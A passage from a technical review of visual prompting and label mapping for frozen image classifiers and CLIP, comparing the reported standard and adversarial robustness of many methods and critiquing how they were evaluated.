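A random mapping doesn't use the counts, so it might assign "doormat" to cats and "tabby" to dogs. The prompt then has to raise the doormat score on pictures of cats. Elsayed and colleagues similarly used "white shark" to stand for three squares.

A frequency-based mapping gives each new class $c$ the output that most often scores highest on its images before any prompt training:

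$$s(c)=\arg\max_s\,\Pr(\text{highest output}=s \mid \text{class } c).$$

Here cats get "tabby" and dogs get "beagle". Two classes may not share an output.

Chen, Yao and colleagues (*Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting*, 2022) noticed that the counts change as the prompt trains. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flowers, the best-matching ImageNet outputs after training included "cardoon", "egret" and "paper towel", none of which were in the mapping before training. Their iterative mapping therefore recomputes the counts in every epoch and then trains the prompt for the new mapping. If training raised the lynx count for cats to 50 and lowered the tabby count to 30, cats would be mapped to "lynx" instead of "tabby". With a ResNet-18, this improved accuracy over earlier prompting methods by 7.9% on the flowers and 6.7% on CIFAR-100.

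All three mappings keep one output per class and discard the rest. Suppose a cat image scores 2 for tabby, 5 for lynx, 3 for beagle and 1 for doormat. The frequency-based mapping uses only the tabby score for "cat" and the beagle score for "dog", so it predicts "dog" even though the network's highest score is for lynx, a kind of cat.

Cai, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming*, instead give the outputs a weight for each class. According to *You Only Reprogram Once*, the basic version estimates these weights from the highest-scoring output of each image, and a variant also uses the probabilities of several top outputs. The simplest weight of this kind is the share of images with a given top output that belong to the class. Of the 40 images with "lynx" on top, 36 are cats, so its weight for "cat" is 0.9. The weights for tabby, beagle and doormat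 are 0.8, 4/60 and 0.4. The cat score becomes

$$0.8\times2+0.9\times5+\tfrac{4}{60}\times3+0.4\times1=6.7,$$

and the dog score is 4.3, so the answer is now correct. "Tabby" is the more common output among cats, but "lynx" is the better evidence for one.

A linear layer trained by gradient descent also uses every output, and its weights can be negative. *You Only Reprogram Once* obtains such a layer without gradient descent. In a single pass over the training images, it records the average score vector $\mu_c$ of each class and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the scores vary together within a class. The system then picks the class with the highest value of

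$$g_c(z)=z^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c-\tfrac12\,\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\log\pi_c,$$

where $z$ contains the frozen scores for the image and $\pi_c$ is the share of training images in class $c$. This is linear discriminant analysis, a method that Fisher introduced in 1936. If the outputs are uncorrelated, each one's weight in the comparison between two classes is the difference in its average score divided by its variance. Suppose cats and dogs differ by 4 in their average tabby score, with a variance of 4, and by 2 in their average lynx score, with a variance of 0.5. The tabby output then gets a weight of 1 and the lynx output a weight of 4. Because estimates of $\Sigma$ are noisy with 1,000 outputs, the method blends the matrix with a multiple of the identity and uses validation images to choose the proportions.

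The table gives average standard accuracy over 12 datasets, in per cent, for an ordinary ResNet-18.

| Mapping | Padding prompt | Overlay prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.2 | – |
| Frequency-based | 37.2 | – |
| Iterative | 40.6 | 43.2 |
| Bayesian-guided, top output | 45.3 | 49.3 |
| Bayesian-guided, several outputs | 46.7 | 50.7 |
| Trained linear layer | 56.3 | 60.8 |
| Discriminant analysis, untrained prompt | 68.6 | 69.1 |

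The last row is directly comparable with the others only for overlay prompts, because its padding runs used a different image size. Its results are still striking, since the other methods trained their prompts for 200 epochs and this one trained no prompt. The main exception is house numbers, where discriminant analysis with an overlay reached 60.6%, compared with 78.3% for the iterative mapping and 83.7% for the trained linear layer. Training the prompt for 20 epochs raised discriminant analysis to 84.7%. ImageNet has no digit classes, so the outputs without a trained prompt probably contain too little information about digits for any mapping to recover.

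In *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, Ye, Chen and Liu (2026) formalise the separate roles of the prompt and the label mapping for frozen models that return only their top label. The prompt determines which source label each image receives, and the mapping converts that label to a target label. If a cat and a dog receive the same source label, no mapping can tell them apart. They also prove an upper bound on the number of training images needed. The bound grows with the sum of two terms, one for the label patterns the prompt can produce and one for the possible mappings.

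An image is robust exactly when every source label an attacker can reach within the perturbation budget maps to the right class. A mapping computed from clean images is based on no evidence about source labels that the classifier assigns only to attacked images.

### What the attacker has to overturn

Every mapping in the table takes the form $Wz+b$, with a row of weights $w_c$ for each new class. The attacker succeeds by making the smallest margin negative:

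$$\min_{k\neq y}\;\big[(w_y-w_k)^\top z(x')+b_y-b_k\big].$$

In a one-to-one mapping, each row contains a single 1, so the margin is the difference between two of the frozen network's scores. Outputs that the mapping leaves out don't affect it. In the cat example, if the system compares only tabby with beagle, raising the doormat score from 1 to 20 doesn't help the attacker. An attack that only changes the frozen network's top label may therefore leave the system's answer unchanged, so a proper test has to attack the mapped scores.

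A small perturbation can lower the margin over class $k$ by about

$$\varepsilon\,\|J^\top(w_y-w_k)\|_1,$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the frozen scores with respect to the pixels. The mapping weights appear in both the margin and the attacker's gain. An additive prompt on a linear classifier changes only the margin.

The earlier linear example shows how much label mapping can affect robustness. Each input was $x=y\,(1,0.1,\dots,0.1)$, with one reliable value $x_1$ and 100 weak ones. The perturbation budget was 0.2. Let $S$ be the sum of the weak values, and suppose the frozen model has three outputs, $A=x_1+S$, $B=S$ and $C=0$.

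| Output for the positive class | Output for the negative class | Clean margin | Attacker's gain | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 11 | 20.2 | 100% | 0% |
| A | B | 1 | 0.2 | 100% | 100% |

Comparing $A$ with $B$ cancels the weak values, which the attacker exploits. The frequency-based mapping would still choose $A$ and $C$, because $A$ scores highest on every positive input and $C$ on every negative one. The clean margin for $A$ and $C$ is also 11 times as large as for $A$ and $B$, and the pair's weakness to attack is not visible in the clean data.

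If the second output were $B=S/2$ instead, no pair of outputs would give a robust classifier, and no additive prompt could make more than half of the inputs robust. A linear mapping could still resist every attack by computing $A-2B=x_1$, a reweighting that a prompt cannot perform on a linear model. This works only if the frozen outputs contain the reliable and fragile information in different proportions. If every output were a multiple of $x_1+S$, no mapping could separate the two kinds of information.

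However, a linear mapping does not automatically find the robust combination. The covariance matrix in *You Only Reprogram Once* measures how scores vary among clean images of a class. A combination of scores that hardly varies on clean images gets a large weight, even if an attacker can change it easily. Choosing weights for robustness requires attacked images or some other measure of $J$.

Some mappings assign several outputs to one class and combine them by taking their maximum or average. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts*, write both rules as weight matrices. An average over $m$ outputs gives each a weight of $1/m$. A maximum gives the highest output a weight of 1 and the others 0, so the weights can change during an attack if a different output becomes the highest. To change the predicted class under a maximum,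 an attacker has to lower every high output of the correct class or raise just one output of a wrong class above them.

### Random and iterative mapping on robust networks

Li and colleagues compared random and iterative label mapping on four adversarially trained networks, using prompts trained on clean images. They again measured conditional robust accuracy under a one-step attack. The table shows their ResNet-18 results, in per cent, for the three datasets where iterative mapping lowered this measure. The last column is the product of the previous two.

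| Dataset | Mapping | Standard accuracy | Conditional robust accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | Random | 50.72 | 46.45 | 23.6 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | Iterative | 59.20 | 41.21 | 24.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random | 3.53 | 75.07 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Iterative | 11.60 | 65.34 | 7.6 |
| House numbers | Random | 32.23 | 71.67 | 23.1 |
| House numbers | Iterative | 34.47 | 61.67 | 21.3 |

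Li and colleagues cite EuroSAT and CIFAR-100, where the share of correct answers that survived the attack fell, as evidence that a better mapping does not guarantee better inheritance of robustness. But robust accuracy rose on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, with the random mapping, the model classified 353 of 10,000 test images correctly, and 265 of those answers survived the attack. With the iterative mapping, it classified 1,160 correctly, and 758 survived. The surviving share fell from 75% to 65% because the number of correct answers grew by a factor of 3.3 and the number of survivors by only 2.9.

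The gain on EuroSAT is much weaker evidence. The iterative mapping raised standard accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points but robust accuracy by only about 0.8, and a difference that small between single runs could easily be due to chance. On the house numbers, both measures fell because the small rise in standard accuracy did not make up for the answers that became easier to overturn.

The same pattern holds across all four networks and eight datasets. When the mapping changed from random to iterative, conditional robust accuracy fell in 14 of the 32 comparisons, but robust accuracy fell appreciably in only three, all on the house-number dataset.

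Zhou and colleagues found the same disagreement between the measures using a 20-step attack at 4/255. On CIFAR-10, with a robust ResNet-18 and a padding prompt trained on clean images, robust accuracy was 17% with a random mapping, 20% with the iterative mapping and 32% with a trained linear layer. Conditional robust accuracy fell in the same order, from 65% to 62% to 57%. The linear layer is the better choice for a user who wants as many correct answers as possible under attack, even though an attack overturns a larger share of its correct answers.

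With an overlay prompt on the same network, replacing the random mapping with the iterative one raised standard accuracy from 41.13% to 58.01% and robust accuracy from 4.51% to 17.77%. Conditional robust accuracy therefore also rose, from 11% to 31%. This may be because a random mapping forces the prompt to steer images towards unrelated outputs, using features that an attacker can easily change.

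### Loosening the outputs before mapping them

Li and colleagues tried to recover some of the accuracy that robust networks lose with their prompt boundary loosening. It divides the frozen outputs into groups, keeps the highest score in each and then applies a one-to-one mapping to the shorter list. With $T$ outputs in each group, the new scores are

$$I_i=\max\big(v_{(i-1)T+1},\,\dots,\,v_{iT}\big).$$

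(The published formula uses $T$ for the number of groups, but that must be a slip. Li and colleagues treat $T=1$ as no loosening, and in the earlier version of the study they set $T=3$ for the 102 flower classes, which three groups could not represent.)

For example, suppose the classifier's scores are 2, 5, 1, 3, 0 and 2, with the first three assigned to the correct class and the last three to the wrong class. Taking the highest score in each group gives 5 and 3. If the correct class previously used only the first output, its score rises from 2 to 5, and an attacker who lowers the 5 must also lower the 2 to bring the class's score below 2. The wrong class also gains outputs that the attacker can raise, so grouping can widen or narrow the margin between the classes.

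If no attack within the budget can change any output by more than $r$, none can change a group's maximum by more than $r$, so taking the maximum does not make the scores more sensitive in the worst case. Both before and after grouping, a margin above $2r$ guarantees that no such attack can change the answer. Loosening the mapping helps when it gives more images such a margin.

Li and colleagues tested it on eight datasets and four robust networks, with both mappings. Standard accuracy rose in 62 of the 64 comparisons. It fell in the other two, both on the vision transformer, from 62.89% to 62.44% on EuroSAT and from 42.44% to 41.31% on pet breeds. Conditional robust accuracy fell in 17 comparisons, but its product with standard accuracy fell in only four.

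Most gains in robust accuracy from loosening are modest. On EuroSAT with a random mapping, robust accuracy rose from 23.1% to 29.4% on the ResNet-50. On traffic signs with the ResNet-18, it rose from 6.6% to 10.9%. On textures, it fell from 10.9% to 10.8% for a Wide-ResNet with the iterative mapping, because conditional robust accuracy dropped by four points.

Li and colleagues say that grouping makes early training easier, and the loss on EuroSAT and traffic signs was lower from the start. They describe the groups as random, but their formula joins neighbouring outputs. This could matter because neighbouring ImageNet classes are often related. If several terriers were grouped together, an attack that turned one terrier into another would be harmless, whereas grouping unrelated outputs would give no such protection.

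The next table shows robust accuracy (%) for prompts trained on clean or attacked images, using the robust ResNet-50 and the iterative mapping.

| Dataset | Clean images | Clean images, loosened | Attacked images | Attacked images, loosened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 6.1 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 10.1 |
| Textures | 7.9 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| Pet breeds | 10.5 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 12.0 |

On textures and pet breeds, loosening a prompt trained on clean images gave higher robust accuracy than adversarial training, which is much slower. On flowers, combining the two methods worked best. These are again single results under a one-step attack, and differences of a point or less mean little. On ordinary networks, Li and colleagues measured only how loosening affected standard accuracy, which rose in 16 of 18 comparisons, usually by one to three points.

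### Adversarially trained prompts on ordinary networks

Zhou and colleagues tested several mappings with adversarially trained prompts on ordinary networks. The table shows their results for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as percentages, with standard accuracy followed by robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 4/255.

| Mapping | Padding prompt | Overlay prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.86 / 8.24 | 29.68 / 3.04 |
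| Frequency-based | 26.22 / 6.62 | 32.25 / 3.58 |
| Iterative | 26.62 / 4.70 | 30.25 / 4.45 |
| Trained linear layer | 40.16 / 17.59 | 44.10 / 24.17 |

All six systems with a one-to-one mapping were less robust than a classifier that assigns every image to the same class, which would score 10%. Choosing the outputs more carefully did not consistently improve robustness. With padding, the random mapping scored higher than the iterative one, whose results varied by 2.4 points between runs.

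The linear layer did much better, as the margin analysis would suggest. But it can reach 10% without using the image, by setting its weights to zero and favouring one class through its bias, so only the 8 to 14 points above that level are evidence of robust classification. With the budget doubled to 8/255 in training and testing, the linear layer reached 15.86% with padding and 18.35% with an overlay, while the one-to-one mappings stayed between 0.5% and 4%.

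The linear layer also has to train on attacked images. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same layer and prompt on clean images, robust accuracy at 4/255 was at most 0.4%. But they trained the layer and the prompt together, and their tables include no run with an adversarially trained layer and a blank prompt, so the prompt may contribute little. Such a run would be especially useful because discriminant analysis reaches high standard accuracy with an untrained prompt.

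One-to-one mappings sometimes work on ordinary weights. Zhou and colleagues also trained prompts with TRADES, which penalizes differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images. On traffic signs, an ordinary XCiT-S12 with the iterative mapping and an overlay reached 41.14% robust accuracy and 68.44% standard accuracy. Adversarial training without the penalty gave 13.13% robust accuracy. With TRADES, the ordinary transformer was more robust than the adversarially trained version of the same network, which reached 28.70%. An ordinary ResNet-18 in the same set-up scored 0.00%, so the result depends heavily on the network. Zhou and colleagues did not check the 41.14% result with AutoAttack, the test most likely to expose gradient masking, which they ran only on a robust source network.

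A trained linear layer can also mask gradients, because training can scale up its weights and biases until the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. One of Zhou and colleagues' results looks suspicious for this reason. An ordinary ResNet-18 with a linear layer and an overlay, all trained on clean traffic signs, kept 8.48% accuracy at 4/255 and 6.66% at 8/255. Doubling the attack budget should reduce a non-robust classifier's accuracy far more. On the robust ResNet-18, it reduced accuracy from 16.32% to 6.26%. An attack whose loss does not depend on the scale of the scores, such as the one in AutoAttack, would show how much of the 8.48% reflects real robustness.

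Conditional robust accuracy can be even more misleading here. On SUN397, a dataset of 397 kinds of scene, the ordinary XCiT-S12 with an adversarially trained prompt and the iterative mapping had standard and robust accuracies of 2.19%, so its conditional robust accuracy was 100%. A system that gives every image the same common label would produce this pattern.

### Output remapping against backdoors

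REFINE (2025) also combines an input transformation with an output remapping, but uses them to defend against backdoors. During training, the attacker chooses the trigger and the output it should produce. A defender who later changes both the inputs and the meaning of the outputs can break the link between the trigger and that output.

An attacker who computes a perturbation for each image can take the new mapping into account. If the remapping only exchanges labels and the defender adjusts the inputs to match, the attacker still has to push one of the frozen classifier's scores above another, and can choose the right pair by knowing which label each output now stands for. A defense's success against a fixed trigger is therefore no evidence that it is robust to adaptive attacks.

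## How do adversarially trained pixel prompts fare on CLIP?

CLIP needs no separate label mapping, because its user describes the classes in words. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which turn their inputs into vectors (embeddings) in a shared space. To separate cats from dogs, the user writes "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the sentence whose embedding is closest in direction to that of the image. In the notation of *Robust CLIP* (2024), the answer is

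$$\arg\max_k\;\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big),$$

where $\phi$ is the image encoder, $\psi$ is the text encoder and $t_k$ is the sentence for class $k$. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes.

If both embeddings have length 1, the cosine is $\psi(t_k)^\top\phi(x)$. The text embeddings, computed from the user's sentences, then act as the rows of a linear output layer's weight matrix. An attacker who perturbs the image changes $\phi(x)$ but not the text embeddings.

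Adversarial training of a pixel prompt $v$ becomes

$$\min_v\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x'+v),\,\psi(t_y))/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(x'+v),\,\psi(t_k))/\tau}}\right].$$

The temperature $\tau$ is a small constant that magnifies differences between cosines. The attacker pushes the image embedding away from the correct sentence and towards a wrong one, and the trainer looks for a pattern that limits this shift. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) introduced this text-guided loss, known as TeCoA, in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. They used it both to learn visual prompts and to fine-tune CLIP by continuing to train its weights.

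### Prompts on ordinary CLIP

Mao and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked better than prompts with the text-guided loss, while prompts worked better without text. They report an average robustness gain of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets, but this figure is for their approach as a whole. Since fine-tuning did better with text, the gain is not evidence of what a prompt can do. The perturbation budget was 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

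Their prompt was also only partly made of pixels. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a border 40 pixels wide plus 200 tokens, which are learned vectors inserted among the image patches inside the transformer. On a 224×224 image, the border has 88,320 learned values, and 200 tokens of 768 values each have 153,600, which together match the 0.24 million parameters the paper lists. Nearly two-thirds of the learned values were therefore inside the network, so someone who controls only the input could not add them.

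Zhou, Lin and colleagues also trained a smaller version with a 30-pixel border and five tokens. About 95% of its learned values are pixels, so it is the closest of these to a pure pixel prompt. Both versions used a frozen, ordinary CLIP with a ViT-B/32 image encoder, a transformer that cuts the image into 32×32-pixel patches. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on ten datasets that the prompts were not trained on. The attack was 100 steps of PGD at 1/255.

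| Prompt on ordinary CLIP | Training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.9 | 4.5 |
| 30-pixel border and 5 tokens | 16 per ImageNet class | 42.0 | 13.0 |
| 40-pixel border and 200 tokens | All of ImageNet | 46.6 | 25.2 |

The mostly-pixel prompt raises robust accuracy by 8.5 points and lowers standard accuracy by 20 points. The larger prompt does better on both, but it has 40 times as many tokens and 80 times as much training data, so it's unclear how much the wider border contributed. Training the larger prompt took 49.9 days on a single GPU, compared with 0.65 days for the smaller one. Although a prompt has few parameters, each training step must run attacks through the whole frozen encoder.

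These results are more trustworthy than many of those on CIFAR-10 because the attack includes the prompt. Since the prompt is one fixed pattern with no selection rule, this is already an adaptive attack. Zhou, Lin and colleagues also ran the two PGD-based attacks from AutoAttack. Under these, the smaller prompt kept 12.7% accuracy on the same ten datasets, almost the same as under PGD, so there is little sign of gradient masking.

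However, the robustness falls quickly as the attack budget grows. With ImageNet included, average accuracy under AutoAttack was 12.5% at 1/255, 5.5% at 2/255 and 2.0% at 4/255. Most of what remained at 4/255 came from Caltech101, a set of easily recognised objects, where accuracy was 15.3%, compared with at most 2.1% on each of the other ten datasets.

The same prompt often failed altogether when Zhou, Lin and colleagues trained it separately for each dataset on a few images per class. With 16 images of each of 37 pet breeds, standard accuracy averaged 56.4% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 38.2 points. This is consistent with two runs at about 83% and one at about 2%, where 2% is roughly chance. On a dataset of 101 foods, training on eight images per class gave 1.00% accuracy in all three runs, the score of a classifier that always gives the same answer. Average standard accuracy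 over 11 datasets stayed between 33% and 34% as the number of images per class increased from one to 16.

Adversarial training failed in one run on the texture dataset, but it worked after Zhou, Lin and colleagues first trained on clean images. They concluded that a prompt can't learn robustness from a few attacked images if CLIP does not yet recognise the clean ones well. The failure resembles that of Chen and colleagues' universal prompt, which made the network's predictions depend less on the image.

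In *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare prompts and fine-tuning under the same attack. They trained both on ImageNet at 1/255 with Mao and colleagues' loss and tested them with ten steps of PGD. They took the prompt from Mao and colleagues, so it presumably includes tokens as well as pixels. The table gives standard accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in per cent.

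| Dataset | CLIP alone | Visual prompt | Fine-tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.69 / 1.15 | 47.93 / 13.62 | 34.89 / 18.89 |
| OxfordPets | 87.44 / 1.04 | 78.00 / 22.95 | 62.12 / 38.35 |
| Flowers102 | 65.46 / 1.14 | 49.45 / 20.42 | 36.80 / 21.94 |
| StanfordCars | 52.02 / 0.02 | 22.00 / 2.98 | 20.91 / 8.76 |

Fine-tuning is more robust on every dataset, as Mao and colleagues found, but the prompt keeps more standard accuracy. On flowers, the prompt's robust accuracy is only 1.5 points lower than fine-tuning's, and its standard accuracy is almost 13 points higher. The prompt is therefore a reasonable compromise on some datasets at this small budget, though adding its tokens requires access to the network's interior.

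Some of the accuracy loss from fine-tuning is avoidable. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) penalised the fine-tuned encoder for departing from the original CLIP's predictions. This raised average robust accuracy by 4.99 points and standard accuracy by 8.72 compared with Mao and colleagues' fine-tuning.

### Pixel prompts on a robust CLIP

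Li, Guan and colleagues report the clearest test of a pixel-only prompt in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*. They used a frozen CLIP ViT-B/32 whose image encoder had already been adversarially trained with TeCoA, and trained either a universal pixel prompt, a text prompt or a new linear output layer.

Their text prompt keeps the class name but replaces "a photo of a" with 16 learned vectors, which the text encoder processes as if they were words. All classes can share the same vectors, or each class can have its own. The linear layer classifies the image embedding directly, without the text encoder.

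The table shows percentages averaged over 11 datasets, under 100 steps of PGD. The methods used all the training images, except on ImageNet, where they used 100 per class. Standard accuracy without a learned prompt differs between the two budgets, evidently because the CLIP model for each had different robust training.

| What training adjusts | Standard, 1/255 | Robust, 1/255 | Standard, 4/255 | Robust, 4/255 |
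|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (hand-written sentences) | 45.2 | 32.1 | 33.0 | 10.3 |
| Pixel prompt | 50.6 | 39.0 | 34.4 | 13.1 |
| Text prompt shared by all classes | 70.9 | 54.3 | 54.9 | 24.8 |
| Text prompt for each class | 73.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 27.0 |
| Linear output layer | 71.1 | 56.9 | 54.9 | 27.5 |

At 1/255, the pixel prompt gains 6.9 points of robust accuracy over the same CLIP without it, and the shared text prompt gains 22.2. At 4/255, the gains are 2.8 and 14.5 points. The pixel prompt also needs more data. With 16 images per class, its gains shrink to 1.5 points at 1/255 and 1.0 at 4/255, and with one image per class it lowers robust accuracy by 0.5 points at 1/255.

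Most of the shared text prompt's lead over the pixel prompt at 1/255 comes from its much higher standard accuracy. Conditional robust accuracy, the share of correct answers that survive the attack, is about 77% with either prompt and 71% with hand-written sentences. At 4/255 the text prompt is ahead on both standard accuracy and conditional robust accuracy, which is 45%, compared with 38% for the pixel prompt.

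A shortage of learned values doesn't explain why the pixel prompt gained much less than the shared text prompt. The text prompt has $16\times512=8{,}192$ values, and Li, Guan and colleagues gave the pixel prompt a size of 52 to match it. A square patch of that size would have 8,112 values. They describe the prompt as a border, though, and a 52-pixel border on a 224×224 image would have 107,328.

The measured gain may also be too high. Li, Guan and colleagues trained the pixel prompt on both clean and attacked images, but computed the perturbations without the prompt. Unlike in the min-max problem above, the attacker never responds to the prompt. Their attack algorithm takes the image and the sentence as inputs, but not the prompt. If they used it unchanged for testing, some of the 2.8 to 6.9 points could come from computing attacks on the model without the prompt and then testing them on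 the model with it.

Two of their other results also count against pixel prompts. The class-wise version, modelled on C-AVP, generalised poorly across the 11 datasets, so they dropped it and used the universal one. The universal pixel prompt also trailed the shared text prompt on a robust CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder, so the gap is not limited to transformers. With 16 images per class and a budget of 1/255, the pixel prompt raised robust accuracy from 22.4% to 25.0%, while the text prompt reached 38.3%.

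The text prompt's lead over the pixel prompt narrows when the classes change. Li, Guan and colleagues trained prompts on ImageNet and applied them to ten other datasets at 4/255. Average robust accuracy was 10.4% for the robust CLIP alone, 11.2% with the pixel prompt and 12.1% with the text prompt. So a large part of the text prompt's advantage in the main table seems to come from fitting a particular dataset's classes, much as a trained label mapping does.

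### What the text side can do about a displaced image embedding

Let $u=\phi(x)$ be the embedding of a clean image and $D(x)$ the set of displacements that an attacker can cause within the budget. With text embeddings $w_k$ of length 1, and ignoring the rescaling of the image embedding, the worst margin over a rival class $k$ is

$$(w_y-w_k)^\top u\;-\;\max_{d\in D(x)}\,(w_k-w_y)^\top d .$$

A text prompt changes $w_y$ and $w_k$, so it affects both terms. It cannot change $D(x)$, which depends only on the image encoder and its input.

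For example, suppose that only two coordinates of the embedding matter, with cats at $(1,1)$ and dogs at $(-1,-1)$. An attacker can shift the first coordinate by 0.3 and the second by 2. If the text embeddings give both coordinates a weight of 1, the margin is 2 and the attacker can reduce it by 2.3. If they give the second coordinate a weight of 0, the margin is 1 and the attacker can reduce it by only 0.3. Better wording has then made the classifier robust without moving any image embedding. But if the attacker can shift both coordinates by 2, no choice of weights makes the classifier robust.

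The limit applies to any output layer. If a perturbed cat photograph can have the same embedding as a dog photograph, CLIP must give both the same answer, whatever text prompts the user writes, so it will get one wrong. Only a change on the image side can separate the two. A pixel prompt makes such a change and could in principle shrink the set of embedding shifts an attacker can cause, but one fixed pattern has to do this for every image.

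This explains why Li, Guan and colleagues needed a robust encoder. On ordinary CLIP, their text prompts did not improve on hand-written sentences, and some training runs collapsed. They add that neither pixel prompts nor a linear layer could make ordinary CLIP effectively robust. The 13.0% that Zhou, Lin and colleagues measured seems to contradict this, but their prompt included tokens and was trained against attacks computed through the prompt, and the attack budget was only 1/255. At 4/255 they measured 2.0%, which is consistent with Li, Guan and colleagues' conclusion.

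Text prompts on ordinary CLIP preserve standard accuracy better. When Zhou, Lin and colleagues trained one on 16 attacked images per class, average standard accuracy was 60.7%, compared with 33.6% for the border-and-token prompt. Neither prompt became more robust with more training images.

On a robust encoder, even the wording of an untrained prompt somewhat affects robust accuracy. Li, Guan and colleagues measured 8.5% with four strings of random letters before the class name and 10.6% with "this is a photo of a". Both attacks used nearly the most damaging sentence for each case, since an attack is weaker if the attacker assumes different wording. For the shared text prompt at 4/255, robust accuracy was 24.8% when the attacker knew the learned vectors and between 35% and 38% when the attacker used one of six other prompts. A secret text prompt, like a secret pixel prompt, can therefore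 look much more robust than it is.

AutoAttack lowered the figures further, to 8.6% for hand-written sentences, 19.7% for the shared text prompt and 22.5% for class-specific ones. Both the shared and class-specific prompts still led the hand-written sentences by at least 11 points. Li, Guan and colleagues did not include the pixel prompt in this comparison, so it is unclear whether its smaller gain would also hold under this stronger attack.

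They also trained a pixel prompt on top of the already trained text prompt. Robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 24.8% to 25.3%, and standard accuracy fell from 54.9% to 54.2%. They take this as a sign that the two prompts complement each other, but half a point is a small gain for a second round of training.

### Counterattacks computed for each image

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) sorts defences of CLIP into adversarial fine-tuning, adversarial prompt tuning and test-time methods, which leave the trained model unchanged and operate on the incoming image. Two test-time methods change the input, as pixel prompts do, but compute a new pattern for each image.

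*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) introduced the test-time counterattack. It relies on an oddity of attacked images that Liu and colleagues describe as anomalous stability. Adding a little random noise to an ordinary photograph moves its CLIP embedding by a certain amount, but the embedding of an attacked image moves abnormally little. The defence uses this to detect an attack, and then looks for a second perturbation that moves the embedding as far as possible from its current position:

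$$\max_{\delta}\;\big\|\phi(x'+\delta)-\phi(x')\big\| .$$

The counterattack has no information about the correct class. It treats the current embedding as suspect, and moving away from it in any direction increases the objective. Nie and colleagues' later defence adds a pull towards the features of the blurred image, so the correction has a specific target.

In Liu and colleagues' test at 1/255, the counterattack raised the robust accuracy of ordinary CLIP from 1.2% to 38.4% on ImageNet, from 1.0% to 57.9% on pet breeds and from close to zero to 33.0% on car models. These figures are roughly two to eleven times those of the visual prompt in the earlier table. With an anti-adversarial perturbation, which makes CLIP more confident in its current answer, robust accuracy on ImageNet was only 8.7%. The counterattack lowered standard accuracy by ten points on ImageNet and by about four on pets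 and cars, probably because the detector also flags some clean images.

The attack determines how comparable these numbers are to those for prompts. Liu and colleagues call their ten-step PGD attack white-box, which could mean that the attacker's gradient passed through both the counterattack and CLIP, or only through CLIP, in which case the test was not adaptive.

An adaptive attacker has two ways in. The first is to avoid detection by making the attacked image as sensitive to noise as a clean one, for instance by maximising

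$$L(x',y)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{n}\big\|\phi(x'+n)-\phi(x')\big\|,$$

where $n$ is random noise and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about looking normal. If the detector then passes the image, CLIP classifies it without any correction. The attacker has some room for this, because ordinary CLIP gets almost nothing right even at 1/255. The second way is to let the defence run and optimise the image so that the answer is still wrong afterwards. The counterattack consists of gradient steps, so the attacker can differentiate through them or approximate them.

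Test-time padding (TTP), the image-specific border described earlier, comes closer to the original pixel prompt. Li, Pang and colleagues designed it because earlier test-time defences did not reliably distinguish clean images from attacked ones, and so lost accuracy on both. TTP reached 39.7% robust accuracy at four times the attack budget used in Liu and colleagues' test, but little of that accuracy came from learning the border.

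The attack was standard PGD, which isn't designed to evade TTP's detector. An attacker who knows the border can compute CLIP's features with and without it and penalise the difference while searching for a wrong answer, as with the noise test. The attacker can also target the correction, which reinforces whatever CLIP predicts most confidently on randomly altered copies of the image. If the attacker averages the loss over many such alterations and finds a perturbation that still works under most of them, CLIP's most confident predictions will tend to be the same wrong class.
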